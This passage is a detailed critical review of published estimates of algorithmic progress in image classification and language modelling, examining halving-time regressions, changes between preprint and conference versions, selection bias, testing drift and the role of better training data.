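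Epoch AI's *direct approach interactive model*, a tool for forecasting when AI will transform the economy, uses the same estimate of 0.4 orders of magnitude a year but keeps an interval, with an 80% range of 0.244 to 0.775 (halving times of about 15 to 4.7 months). But the written specification of its simulation has a normal distribution centred on 0.55, or 3.5× a year instead of 2.5×, before an adjustment for the difference between vision and other fields. That distribution's 80% range is 0.35 to 0.75, the same as the range from an internal poll that the vision estimate had replaced, so the specification may be out of date.

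### One rate for every year

The formula has a single $\alpha_{\text{year}}$ for the whole period, so a large jump in one year ends up partly in the slope and partly in the errors for individual models.

The paper's other main result divides the improvement between pairs of networks among algorithms, compute and data. Since the terms multiply, the credit for each depends on the order in which they change, so Erdil and Besiroglu average over all six orders, a method known as the Shapley value. BiT-L and ViT-e, in the table below, are later and much larger networks.

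| From | To | Algorithms | Compute | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | ResNet-50 | 65% | 35% | – |
| AlexNet | ViT-e | 42% | 44% | 15% |
| ResNet-50 | ViT-e | 34% | 41% | 25% |
| ResNeXt-101 | BiT-L | 25% | 50% | 25% |

Epoch AI's summary puts the overall split at roughly 45% algorithms, 45% compute and 10% data. The algorithms' share is smaller for the later pairs, and Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that algorithms mattered more in the early years. The share falls because compute and data grew so much between the later networks. It can't show that algorithmic progress slowed down, because the formula can't represent a slowdown. The shares also call for some caution because the error reductions reported with them don't add up. The paper gives 23.7 points from AlexNet to ResNet-50 and 13.8 from ResNet-50 to ViT-e, but only 27.6 from AlexNet to ViT-e.

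Tying the rate to the calendar has other drawbacks. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, objects that a similar formula for language models does not allow one laboratory to have better algorithms than another in the same year. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that growing compute budgets may drive the measured gains more than the passage of time does.

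The data were too sparse to replace the constant rate with a separate coefficient for each year, which would have shown a jump as a large difference between two neighbouring years. Erdil and Besiroglu write that their "data is simply not sufficiently high quality to answer such questions" as whether the pace changed.

Their coefficients show how hard such a jump would be to detect. With ample data, a sudden fourfold gain in efficiency would raise a network's accuracy from 80% to about 83%, and a 64-fold gain would raise it to only about 88%. A different way of cropping the test images or a better-tuned training schedule might also add three points, so a fourfold jump in 2014 or 2015 could be present in these data without being recognisable.

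## Language modelling estimated from 231 published models

Ho and colleagues applied the same kind of regression to language models, using nearly twice as many networks as the vision study. They estimated a halving time of about eight months for 2012 to 2023. Despite the extra data, their 90% interval runs from about 2 to 22 months, which is if anything wider than the one for image classifiers. Some of that width comes from including uncertainty about the formula as well as sampling error. Much of the rest arises because newer language models also tend to be larger, a problem that more data of the same kind would hardly reduce.

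### Three benchmarks and one formula

The scores come from three collections of English text: Penn Treebank, WikiText-2 and WikiText-103. The two WikiText collections consist of Wikipedia articles and share a test set, but WikiText-103 has a much larger training set. Ho and colleagues collected about 410 models from 226 papers and ran some evaluations themselves. For 231 of the models, they had the perplexity, publication date, number of parameters and amount of training text that the formula requires. Somewhat more than half of the 231 are older designs, mostly recurrent networks, which read a text one token at a time. The rest are transformers. The main fit includes at most three models per paper, which excludes about 50 of the 231.

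The formula adds a term for model size to a term for data, and both shrink as the years pass:

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}\,e^{-\alpha_{\text{year}}t} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}\,e^{-\beta_{\text{year}}t}$$

Here $L$ is the loss, $N$ the number of parameters, $D$ the number of training tokens and $t$ the time in years since a reference date. The scaling law behind this equation also has a constant term for the minimum loss, which Ho and colleagues usually set to zero because they could not estimate it reliably from their data.

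Each term has its own halving time, derived in the same way as for image classifiers:

$$T_N = \ln 2 \times \frac{\alpha}{\alpha_{\text{year}}}, \qquad T_D = \ln 2 \times \frac{\beta}{\beta_{\text{year}}}, \qquad \frac{1}{T_C} = \frac{1}{T_N} + \frac{1}{T_D}$$

The last equation combines the rates for parameters and data into a halving time for compute. Training compute is about $6ND$, so savings in parameters and data multiply, and their rates add. If the parameters needed halve every 24 months and the data needed halves every 12 months, the compute needed halves every 8 months.

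This calculation holds each term of the formula constant, but holding only their total constant might take less compute. Ho and colleagues repeated the calculation assuming that developers always split their compute in the best way, and got the same answer.

In the published fit, $\alpha$ is 0.083 and $\alpha_{\text{year}}$ is −0.001, so parameter efficiency hardly changed. With $\beta$ at 0.030 and $\beta_{\text{year}}$ at 0.038, the natural logarithm of data efficiency grew by about 1.27 a year. Together these give a halving time of 6.6 months. Ho and colleagues report 6.1 months, which is the median of the bootstrap resamples.

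### Fifteen structures

Such a formula might include different rates of progress for different benchmarks, or separate scaling exponents for transformers. Ho and colleagues tried 15 structures, each with six strengths of a penalty that pulls the coefficients towards zero, for a total of 90 combinations. They compared these using leave-one-out cross-validation, which fits the formula to all the models but one, predicts the loss of the model left out, and repeats this for every model. The table gives the lowest average squared error for some of the structures, along with a few that served only as comparisons.

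| Structure | Squared error |
|---|---|
| Separate rates of progress for each benchmark | 0.042 |
| Separate scaling exponents for transformers | 0.044 |
| Progress in parameter efficiency only | 0.046 |
| Progress in data efficiency only | 0.047 |
| Preferred structure (progress in both, same rates everywhere) | 0.047 |
| Total compute in place of parameters and data | 0.055 |
| No progress, separate exponents for transformers | 0.057 |
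| No progress | 0.063 |

Ho and colleagues chose their preferred structure because it predicts nearly as well as the best one, has fewer coefficients and gives a single rate of progress. Its error of 0.047 means that the prediction for a single model is typically off by about 0.22 in the loss. They estimate that a year of algorithmic progress lowers perplexity by around 10%, or about 0.1 in the loss, so the typical error is about twice a year's progress.

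The table gives fairly good evidence that efficiency improved, since leaving progress out of the formula raises the error by about a third. Formulas with progress only in parameters, only in data, or in both predict equally well, so there is almost no evidence about which of these the improvement came from.

Giving transformers their own exponents, without any yearly progress, closes nearly 40% of the gap between the no-progress model and the preferred one. This is only weak evidence that a single innovation explains a good part of the trend, because the same comparison in Ho and colleagues' March 2024 preprint, which used an earlier version of the data, shows no benefit from separate exponents.

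Some of the published text seems to predate the final table. It still says that the preferred structure outperforms the one with separate transformer exponents, which was true in the preprint but no longer is. It also says that the compute-only structure is far worse than any other, but that structure's error fell from 0.72 in the preprint to 0.055 in the final table, which is better than the structure with no algorithmic progress. This matters a little because the compute-only structure gives halving times of only one to five months.

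A good reason to reject the compute-only structure is still that it treats a model with one parameter and 10<sup>24</sup> training tokens as equal to a model with 10<sup>12</sup> parameters and 10<sup>12</sup> training tokens.

### From 8.4 months to 6.1

The estimate changed between the preprint and the version published later in 2024 at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. Both versions report an estimate from the preferred structure and a pooled estimate that combines the bootstrap results from several structures.

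| Version | Preferred structure (months) | Pooled structures (months) |
|---|---|---|
| Preprint, 95% interval | 8.4 (4.5 to 14.3) | 7.8 (1.5 to 17.6) |
| NeurIPS, 95% interval | 6.1 (2.4 to 14.8) | 7.5 (0.9 to 24.6) |
| NeurIPS, 90% interval | 6.1 (3.3 to 11.3) | 7.5 (1.7 to 22.5) |

Ho and colleagues attribute the change to rechecking the data and correcting errors, and to a new pooling method. The preprint pooled the ten combinations of structure and penalty with the lowest prediction errors. According to its table, those ten used only five of the 15 structures, several of them two or three times with different penalties. The NeurIPS version includes nearly all the structures, each once with its best penalty. The estimates in the new pool therefore vary more, and its interval is wider.

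Pooling can't affect the preferred structure, so the change from 8.4 to 6.1 months must come mostly from the corrected data. Ho and colleagues correctly note that the change is well within the uncertainty they had already stated, but it is still large. It raises the yearly gain from 2.7× to 3.9× and multiplies the total gain over nine years by almost 30.

Ho and colleagues label the interval of 1.7 to 22.5 months inconsistently. In the NeurIPS version, they call it a 95% interval in the main results section but a 90% interval in an appendix. In the abstract, they round it to 2 to 22 months, also at 90%. The 90% label must be right, because another note in the paper gives 0.9 to 24.6 months as the 95% interval.

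Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), written by Ho, still uses the 95% label. It restates the result as 3× a year with a 95% interval of 1.5× to 64×, which corresponds to halving times of 22 and 2 months. Ho also mentions a bug that Whitfill found in the code, which changed the numbers very little. Epoch AI's summary of the study still shows the preprint's 5 to 14 months.

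Comparing the two abstracts is also misleading because the preprint's abstract gives the interval for the preferred structure (5 to 14 months), while the later one gives the interval for the pool (2 to 22 months). A reader may therefore attribute all of the widening to the data. For the preferred structure alone, the upper end hardly moved and the lower end fell from 4.5 to 2.4 months.

The pooled interval is the more useful of the two. It gives an idea of how much the estimate depends on the choice of structure, although nearly all the structures assume that efficiency grows at a constant exponential rate. It isn't strictly a confidence interval, because the structures weren't sampled at random and each one counts equally however well it predicts.

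### Newer models are also larger

Developers spent more on training nearly every year while also adopting better methods. In its summary, Epoch AI gives this as one reason the contributions of spending and better methods are hard to separate. According to Gundlach and colleagues, the training compute of notable models has grown about 4.1× a year.

Suppose, in the extreme case, that every model used exactly 4.1 times as much compute as the previous year's models, and that the loss fell by about 11% a year (0.12 in natural log). The share of that fall credited to compute rather than algorithms would then depend entirely on the scaling exponent.

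| Scaling exponent | Halving time (months) | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 3.2 | 13× |
| 0.05 | 8.4 | 2.7× |
| 0.07 | 27 | 1.35× |

All three rows fit such data perfectly. With a slightly larger exponent, compute accounts for more of the yearly fall in the loss and algorithms for less, and each unit of the algorithms' share converts into a smaller saving. Only models that depart from the pattern, such as small models from late years or large ones from early years, could help distinguish between the rows.

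The real data do contain such models. They span more than eight orders of magnitude in compute, and their ratio of parameters to tokens varies by more than five orders of magnitude. The data therefore constrain the exponent but leave enough uncertainty to matter, and the fitted values are very low. Whitfill points out that controlled experiments put the data exponent at about 0.37, roughly ten times the fitted one, and suspects selection bias. Ho and colleagues instead attribute the low values to the range of their data. About 80% of the models with known compute lie between 4 × 10<sup>17</sup> and 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, where scaling laws with very different exponents have similar slopes.

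The two yearly coefficients are also hard to estimate separately. Models with more parameters usually train on more text, so better use of either can account for falling losses in the fit. Resamples that give a high $\alpha_{\text{year}}$ tend to give a low $\beta_{\text{year}}$, and vice versa. Neither coefficient is significant at the 5% level by itself. Ho later wrote that small changes to the fitting procedure could shift most of the gain from data efficiency to parameter efficiency, while the total gain in compute efficiency was much more stable.

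To show that there was progress overall, Ho and colleagues drew 1,000 resamples, and $\alpha_{\text{year}} + \beta_{\text{year}}$ was positive in 94.9% of them (95.2% in the preprint).

Still, the 95% interval for the halving time under the preferred structure does not include negative values, probably because the halving time combines the yearly coefficients differently. It divides each coefficient by its scaling exponent before adding them. Because the data exponent is so small, a modest gain in data efficiency can outweigh a larger loss in the parameter term.

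### What counts as training data

Early language models often trained on the same small text dozens or hundreds of times. The preferred fit sets $D$ to the size of that text and ignores the repetitions. One alternative counts every token processed in training, including repeats. Another gives repeats a declining value, because experiments show that they help less and less after about four passes. Many papers don't report the number of passes. Ho and colleagues either dropped those models (about 100) or assumed a single pass. The table gives medians and 95% intervals in months.

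| Definition of training data | Preprint | NeurIPS version |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the text | 8.4 (4.5 to 14.3) | 6.1 (2.6 to 14.8) |
| Tokens seen | 3.5 (1.4 to 20.9) | 3.0 (0.9 to 22.0) |
| Tokens seen, one pass assumed if unknown | 9.1 (4.8 to 16.9) | 1.7 (−7.3 to 20.2) |
| Declining value | 5.7 (1.7 to 28.0) | 3.4 (0.9 to 10.9) |
| Declining value, one pass assumed if unknown | 9.2 (4.8 to 18.1) | 5.8 (2.4 to 16.4) |

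The medians in the NeurIPS version run from 1.7 to 6.1 months, or from about 130× a year down to 3.9×. In the preprint, Ho and colleagues concluded from this comparison that their result was robust. In the later version they describe the estimates as overlapping but highly noisy, which seems the better reading. The third row fell from 9.1 months to 1.7 after corrections to the data that were supposed to be minor. (The 2.6 in the first row and the 2.4 in the earlier table are the lower end of the same interval, so the ends themselves are only good to a few tenths of a month.)

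Ho and colleagues prefer to define $D$ as the size of the training text rather than count every token processed, sensibly reasoning that the hundredth pass through a text is worth far less than the first. But a model trained on its text 100 times uses 100 times as much compute as $6ND$ gives under this definition. For such models, the "compute" whose halving time they estimate is much smaller than the compute actually used.

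### Negative halving times

At a halving time of −12 months, algorithms get worse so fast that the compute needed for a fixed performance doubles every year.

Negative values also appear when Ho and colleagues fit the formula to only the non-transformer models. Rapid progress among these older designs would show that the trend didn't depend on the transformer, but the subset is only about half the data and the intervals are wide. The preprint gives a median of 8.8 months with a 95% interval of −30.6 to 34.8, and the NeurIPS version gives a 90% interval of −11.7 to 8.0.

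An interval like this is easy to misread. It seems to say that the halving time is probably somewhere around zero and certainly not as long as 24 months. But a halving time close to zero is infinitely fast change, and no change at all corresponds to a halving time of infinity, positive or negative. Translated into yearly rates, the order is different:

| Halving time (months) | Change in efficiency per year |
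|---|---|
| 8.0 | 2.8× |
| 24 | 1.41× |
| Infinite | 1× (no change) |
| −24 | 0.71× |
| −11.7 | 0.49× |

Sorting the resamples by halving time and cutting off 5% at each end removes the results closest to zero growth and keeps the most extreme growth rates. If Ho and colleagues formed the interval this way, 90% of their resamples showed efficiency either growing by more than 2.8× a year or falling by more than half. Neither is believable for recurrent networks in the 2010s. The subset has too little information to determine how fast the older designs improved, or whether they did.

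### Other checks

Several further checks in the NeurIPS version changed one assumption at a time.

| Change to the preferred fit | Median (months) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.1 | 3.3 to 11.3 |
| A floor under the loss | 5.4 | 2.4 to 10.8 |
| A term for vocabulary size | 5.5 | 2.6 to 11.8 |
| Only models trained on the benchmark's training text, not its test text | 5.7 | 1.7 to 12.6 |
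| Correlated errors for models from the same paper | 4.5 | 1.5 to 9.9 |

These results agree fairly well, but they share the same data and nearly the same formula, so their agreement is weaker support than agreement among five independent studies would be. The preprint's versions of the checks also agreed with one another, at 8 to 9 months.

Ho and colleagues also ran a more independent check that does not use the formula. They picked models with about the same loss as a well-known one and fitted a line to the compute those models used. Models at the level of Megatron-LM, a transformer from 2019, gave a halving time of 11.7 months, and those at the level of ALiBi, a later transformer, gave 16.6 months. Both values lie inside the pooled interval, as Ho and colleagues note, but outside the 90% interval of the preferred structure. This does not refute the preferred structure, because each line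 is fitted to only a handful of models and two other loss levels in the preprint gave 5.9 and 6.9 months, but it is one more reason to prefer the pooled interval.

No check fully controls for context length, the amount of preceding text a model can use for each prediction. Later models generally had longer contexts, which lowers their loss. Ho and colleagues roughly estimate that the yearly reduction in loss from longer contexts may have been 10% to 60% as large as the reduction from algorithmic progress. Whether to subtract this effect from algorithmic progress is partly a matter of definition, since making long contexts practical took algorithmic work.

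### The 22,000-fold total

In the study's best-known estimate, Ho and colleagues calculate that better algorithms improved performance between 2014 and 2023 as much as 22,000 times more compute would have. Nine years are 108 months, or 14.4 halvings at 7.5 months each, and $2^{14.4}$ is about 22,000. Other halving times from the same study give very different results.

| Halving time (months) | Halvings in nine years | Total gain |
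|---|---|---|
| 1.7 (fast end of the pooled 90% interval) | 63.5 | 1.3 × 10<sup>19</sup> |
| 6.1 (preferred structure) | 17.7 | about 210,000 |
| 7.5 (pooled median) | 14.4 | about 22,000 |
| 8 (the rounded headline) | 13.5 | about 12,000 |
| 22.5 (slow end) | 4.8 | about 28 |

The first row is absurd, because it would mean that the algorithms of 2023 could match a 2014-style model trained with 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP by using fewer than a million FLOP, about enough to train a network of 100,000 parameters on a single token. Ho and colleagues say they are sceptical of the fast end. The slow end, a 28-fold gain in nine years, is lower than most people in the field would guess, but these data don't rule it out.

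Even rounding matters here, since the headline doubling time of eight months gives about half the published total gain of 22,000-fold. Gundlach and colleagues quote that total with eight months and the years 2012 to 2023, but eleven years at that rate would give about 93,000-fold. The preprint also reports 22,000-fold, although its pooled median of 7.8 months gives about 15,000-fold.

Ho and colleagues conclude that growing compute budgets contributed more than algorithms. They say physical compute grew about a million-fold over the same nine years, which is 20 doublings, compared with 14.4 from algorithms. The two contributions would be equal at a halving time of 5.4 months, which lies inside both the preferred and the pooled interval. A separate breakdown attributes 5% to 40% of the improvement to algorithms, but it relies on point estimates, so it doesn't settle the question. The conclusion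 is more likely right than wrong, but the data don't establish it.

The total is also an extrapolation. No pair of models in the data shows a gain of 22,000×, or even 10,000×. Ho and colleagues think this is unsurprising, because nobody in 2014 trained a language model with enough compute for such a comparison. They also warn that some innovations help only large models and others only small ones, so a recent method may save much less than 22,000× at a 2014-sized compute budget.

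*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 forum post, takes this warning further and argues that the eight-month figure is mostly an artefact. Suppose developers switched to the transformer in 2018 and changed nothing afterwards, and its advantage over older designs is ten times as large at the scale used in 2025 as at the scale used in 2018. A formula with a yearly trend would then show a tenfold gain over seven years, or about 39% a year, even though developers had introduced no new ideas after the switch.

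The proposed mechanism is sound, because a formula with the same exponents for every design cannot account for a growing advantage in any other way. It is unclear how much of the eight months this explains. The structure with separate transformer exponents predicts slightly better, which is only weak evidence for the argument.

### A break in 2017?

In one direct test for a change of pace, Ho and colleagues let the rate of progress differ before and after the start of a chosen year, and repeated the fit for each year from 2016 to 2020. The median halving time was shorter after the cutoff in all five cases, but the difference was marginal for every year except 2017, where it was very pronounced.

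The difference at the 2017 cutoff may not be an effect of the transformer, even though the transformer was introduced that year. The earliest modern-type transformer in the data is from 2018, so a cutoff at the start of 2018 should separate old designs from new ones more cleanly, but it shows little difference. A lasting change of pace in 2017 should also produce a smaller difference at the neighbouring cutoffs, because moving the cutoff by a year reassigns only one year's models. Data from before 2017 are sparse, and a few unusual models may be enough to produce the 2017 result. One large difference among five cutoffs is also less surprising than it would be in a single planned test.

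Ho and colleagues use the test mainly as evidence against the idea that progress slowed after the transformer arrived, since the rate after 2018 is if anything slightly higher. They don't treat it as strong evidence of a drastic speed-up. They also call the test under-powered, so it would probably miss a moderate change. The test is designed to detect a lasting change in pace, but a single jump followed by a return to the old pace could make progress look faster on either side of the cutoff, depending on where the jump falls.

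Changes in scoring could look like such a jump. Around the time of the first GPT models, developers switched from vocabularies of whole words to word pieces. In one older recurrent network, that switch alone lowered perplexity by about 30%. The same reduction would otherwise take more than ten times as much compute, at a loss of 3 and with the study's scaling exponent of about 0.05. Ho and colleagues expect the switch to appear in their data as a one-time change that may exaggerate progress in those years, when the transformer also arrived.

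## Errors that the published intervals leave out

A bootstrap can't reveal an error that affects all of the data, because every resample contains it. Such an error is a bias, and collecting more data of the same kind doesn't shrink it. If an estimate is biased by one standard error, its 95% intervals contain the true value about 83% of the time. With four times as many models, the standard error halves, so the same bias amounts to two standard errors and the intervals contain the true value only 48% of the time. With sixteen times as many models, they contain it 2% of the time.

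Estimates of algorithmic progress are especially prone to bias because nobody observes the quality of an algorithm directly. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) explains that researchers usually measure progress as whatever improvement compute doesn't account for, much as economists measure productivity by the growth that capital and labour don't account for. That remainder also includes the effects of more lenient scoring, better training text and errors in estimating the effect of compute.

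### Better algorithms and larger budgets

Whitfill works out what happens to the estimate if some developers have better algorithms than others in the same year, which the formula that Ho and colleagues fitted rules out. To keep the algebra short, the note considers only the data term and leaves out the floor under the loss:

$$\ln L = \ln B - \beta \ln D - \beta_{\text{year}}\,t - \beta\,\varepsilon$$

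The symbols are the same as in Ho and colleagues' formula, except for $\varepsilon$, which is how far a developer's algorithms are above or below the average for that year, on a logarithmic scale. The true rate of progress is $r = \beta_{\text{year}}/\beta$. The regression omits the last term because nobody recorded $\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon$ were unrelated to $D$, omitting it would only add noise. But developers choose how much data and compute to use, and Whitfill argues that they choose after learning from small experiments how good their algorithms are.

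If developers with better algorithms also use more data than their competitors in the same year, their losses are low for both reasons, but the regression attributes the whole difference to data. The fitted $\beta$ is then too high, which leaves too little of the yearly fall in loss to be explained by algorithms, so the estimated rate of progress is too low. Both errors reverse if developers with better algorithms use less data. Whitfill proves this for the case where data sets have grown, more data lowers loss and algorithms have improved, provided that any negative link between $D$ and $\varepsilon$ isn't extremely strong. The same reasoning applies to model size.

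The result of the proof can be rearranged into a simple form:

$$\hat{r} + g = (r + g)\,\frac{v}{v + c}$$

where $\hat{r}$ is the estimated rate, $g$ the yearly growth of $\ln D$, $v$ the variance of $\ln D$ around its trend, and $c$ the covariance of $\ln D$ and $\varepsilon$. If models from the same year differ little in size, $v$ is small and even a weak link between size and quality does a lot of damage.

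A hypothetical data set of four models shows how large this error can be. Two laboratories each train one model a year for two years, and each doubles its algorithmic efficiency from the first year to the second, so true progress is 2× a year. Loss depends only on effective compute. In one scenario the laboratory with the larger budget has the better algorithms, and in the other the laboratory with the smaller budget does.

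| Model | Year | Compute | Efficiency, larger lab better | Effective compute | Efficiency, smaller lab better | Effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 1 | 4 | 2 | 8 | 1 | 4 |
| C | 2 | 4 | 2 | 8 | 4 | 16 |
| D | 2 | 16 | 4 | 64 | 2 | 32 |

An analyst sees only the year, the compute and the loss. If the larger laboratory is better, B and C have the same compute and the same loss a year apart, so the analyst finds no progress. If the smaller laboratory is better, C has four times the effective compute of B. Within each year, however, quadrupling compute only doubled effective compute, so the analyst equates the difference between B and C with 16 times as much compute and estimates progress at 16× a year. Both fits are perfect, and any three of the four models are enough to determine them, so a bootstrap would give an interval of zero width around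 the wrong answer.

### The size and direction of the bias

Whitfill tested the argument with simulated losses, keeping the real dates and data-set sizes from Ho and colleagues' data. Whitfill set the true exponent to 0.37 and the true rate of progress in data efficiency to 45% a year. Hidden quality was unrelated to the date and followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of half the average progress accumulated in the data. Whitfill varied its correlation with $\ln D$ from −1 to 1 and ran 1,000 simulations at each value.

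| Correlation of hidden quality with data size | Estimated rate per year | Halving time for data (months) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 16.5% | about 50 |
| 0 (unbiased) | 45% | about 18 |
| −0.5 | 93% | about 9 |

By the formula above, an error of about 25% in the fitted exponent is enough to produce either biased result. Whitfill warns against taking the magnitudes too seriously, because they depend on an assumption about how much hidden quality varies.

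There is some evidence that algorithmic efficiency varies a lot between models. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, analysed 809 models released between 2022 and 2025, using scores on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. They estimate that the most efficient developer got about 61 times as much out of its compute as small developers did. Even among models from the same developer, after adjusting for release date, the 90th percentile was 41 times as efficient as the 10th. These figures include differences in training data and fine-tuning, and come from a regression that could suffer from selection bias. But they suggest that assuming everyone has equally good algorithms is a poor approximation.

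The direction of the bias is much less clear. Whitfill thinks a positive link is plausible because companies with the largest data sets also tend to have the best engineers. A negative link is also plausible because a company whose algorithms already give it the best product has less reason to pay for scale. Mertens and colleagues find that developers of larger models were less efficient, which would mean that published rates are too high, but the relationship isn't statistically significant and is based on little more than a dozen developers and groups of developers.

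Whitfill also makes a rough guess that the rate is overstated by a factor of about nine, assuming that only $\beta$ is wrong and that the experimental value of 0.37 should replace a fitted value of about 0.04. Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument, and it fits poorly with the note's own algebra, in which selection also distorts $\beta_{\text{year}}$. The simulation results imply that $\ln D$ grew by about 0.95 a year, and the published fit puts progress in data efficiency at about 1.27, for a sum of 2.22. A ninth of that is 0.25, which is less than the growth in data alone, so $r$ would have to be about −0.7. The data efficiency of algorithms would then have halved every year.

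Selection probably explains only a small part of the gap between the exponents. The floor under the loss may explain more. The experimental formula includes a floor, but the preferred regression omits it, which lowers the fitted exponent. Ho and colleagues discount this explanation because adding a floor hardly changed their exponents. But the floor they estimated for WikiText-103 was zero, so their check is weak evidence about the effect of a realistic floor.

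Later accounts of the note are sometimes imprecise. Gundlach and colleagues write that correcting for the bias "may reduce estimated progress by about an order of magnitude", but don't mention that the correction could also increase the estimate. Since they have just quoted the 22,000-fold total, a reader could take this to mean a total of about 2,000-fold. A ninefold error in the rate would have a much larger effect, lengthening a halving time of 7.5 months to 68 and cutting the nine-year total to about threefold.

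In a newsletter for Epoch AI, Ho accepts that the assumption of equal quality across laboratories is false and calls the objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". Ho also says that relaxing some of the statistical assumptions could change some estimates by close to an order of magnitude, apparently referring to Whitfill's factor of nine. Ho still thinks that progress of several times a year is likely, partly because different methods agree on it. This agreement is only moderately reassuring, since Ho also says that the methods have similar weaknesses, and a shared bias would make them agree.

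Whitfill suggests two ways to separate the effects of compute and algorithms. Researchers could run experiments in which they assign compute or algorithms themselves, or they could look for an outside event that changed developers' compute without changing their algorithms. A sudden chip shortage might not qualify, because it would also give developers a reason to look for better algorithms.

### Changes in how models are tested

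Published perplexities aren't fully comparable, because researchers prepare the test text and run the test in different ways. If these differences are unrelated to a model's date or size, they add noise, and the bootstrap interval widens accordingly. If their average effect changes over the years, that drift becomes part of the regression's estimate of algorithmic progress, and the interval doesn't reflect the error.

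Ho and colleagues list the main differences with examples of their size. The last column mostly follows their judgement.

| Difference | Example of its effect | Noise or drift |
|---|---|---|
| Word pieces instead of whole words | Perplexity about 30% lower in one older recurrent network | One-time drift that exaggerates progress around the first GPT models |
| Wikipedia and other high-quality text added to the training data | Perplexity down from 8.27 to 5.59 in one model with 1.3 billion parameters | Temporary drift: a few models, including GPT-2, look too weak |
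| Undoing formatting quirks in the test text | Perplexity about 10% lower | Mostly noise |
| Letting the model adapt during the test | Sometimes as large as for formatting | Mostly noise |
| Moving the test window in longer strides | Perplexity up to about 10% higher | Mostly noise |
| Longer context | Yearly fall in loss 10% to 60% as large as that from algorithms | Drift |

Some of the noise could also include a systematic trend over time. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that researchers may have gradually adopted more favourable test procedures, which would inflate the estimate of progress. Long strides would lower it, because they leave the model with less preceding text for many of its predictions. Researchers use them mainly to save compute when testing large models, which tend to be recent.

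Ho and colleagues reply that a year of algorithmic progress lowers perplexity by around 10%, much more than changes in testing could plausibly produce year after year. This is a good argument that testing doesn't explain the whole trend, but a few one-time changes could still add up to part of it. A 30% reduction in perplexity that applied to every model would equal 3.4 years of progress at that pace, out of the 11 years in the study. The switch to word pieces probably affected far fewer models, since most models tested on the same benchmark have vocabularies of similar size. That would also explain why adding a term for vocabulary size barely changed the halving time.

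Longer context may explain part of the yearly fall in loss that the regression credits to algorithms. The estimated rate of progress is roughly proportional to that fall, so attributing a tenth of it to context length would lengthen a halving time of 8 months to about 9, and attributing 60% would lengthen it to 20. The 60% correction alone would move the central estimate almost to the slow end of the published interval.

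### Better data counted as better algorithms

A developer can also reach the same loss with fewer tokens by choosing better text. Ho and colleagues say their model can't separate gains from better text from gains due to algorithms that learn more from the same text, so both count as algorithmic progress.

Beren Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) argues that data account for most of the recent gains. Millidge's best example compares Qwen3, a 2025 model from Alibaba, with Meta's Llama 2 of 2023. Their designs and training set-ups are nearly the same, but Qwen3 performs vastly better. Millidge attributes this mainly to a larger training set aimed much more closely at the skills that benchmarks measure. Millidge acknowledges having no detailed evidence and proposes gathering some by training old and new designs on old and new data, with compute held fixed.

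Dwarkesh Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, ran a version of this experiment. They picked a representative public model recipe and a representative public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained combinations of them with up to 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, and the collections from OpenWebText (pages linked from Reddit) to UltraFineWeb (text filtered with a classifier trained to predict which text improves a model). Losses on different training texts aren't comparable, so Patel and Han scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, most of them multiple-choice.

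| Source of improvement | Gain per year | Range (one standard deviation) | Gain over six years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 1.51× | 1.45 to 1.57 | 12.0× |
| Model recipe | 1.24× | 1.19 to 1.29 | 3.7× |
| Both together | 1.57× | 1.49 to 1.65 | about 15× |

The separate gains from better data and better recipes multiply to 44×, but the joint gain is only about 15×. How much credit data get therefore depends on whether one improves the data or the recipe first. If one adds the separate gains, measured in doublings, data contributed about two thirds of the total. Patel and Han conclude that data and recipes improve models almost independently, because adding their separate effects explains 88% of the variation in benchmark scores. But additive effects on scores don't imply that the compute savings multiply.

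Patel and Han list several limits of their study. They tuned the recipes only lightly, so the recipe gains are more uncertain than their ranges suggest. They gave all models the same tokenizer and context length, which excludes any gains from those sources. They also suspect that careful filtering matters less for large models, which have capacity to spare for mediocre text, while some recipe improvements may help only at larger scales.

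The choice of test also matters. On one set of benchmarks, models trained on the Pile, a collection from 22 sources including scientific papers and legal opinions, did much worse than models trained on the older OpenWebText. Yet the paper that introduced the Pile reported the fall in WikiText perplexity from 8.27 to 5.59, though it compared the Pile with a different collection. The contrast still shows that the same data can count as progress on one measure and as a step backwards on another.

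The result therefore doesn't carry over directly to the eight-month halving time, which comes from perplexity. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* makes a similar distinction, saying that better data should improve benchmark scores and practical uses but probably not perplexity. It offers a guess that data contributed about 8× to the efficiency of a recent small model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. That guess is close to Patel and Han's 12×.

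In reply to Patel and Han, Gundlach and colleagues concede that new collections such as UltraFineWeb could have a larger effect than earlier ones. But they cite an earlier comparison of training sets at 10<sup>20</sup> to 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, in which most historical web collections differed in efficiency by at most a factor of three. The makers of the best new collection in that comparison claimed a tenfold gain. These numbers are compatible with 12× at a smaller scale, but we can't tell from them how much of the difference comes from scale, the choice of collections or the benchmarks.

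Better data may also change how fast performance improves with scale, and a single fixed exponent can't represent that change. *How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs* describes this effect as poorly understood. Its experiments involved more than 2,000 models and 23 training sets that differed in duplicate removal, filtering and rewriting by language models.

Efficiency gains can also look too large when a small model is trained on the outputs of a larger one, a method called distillation, and the larger model's compute isn't counted. Ho's newsletter gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's performance with about 3% of the teacher's training compute. That looks like a gain of more than 30× if only DistilBERT's own training is counted. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models from the eight-month estimate, but this isn't always possible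 with newer models, because developers often don't disclose where their training data came from.

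## Estimates from the benchmark scores of recent models

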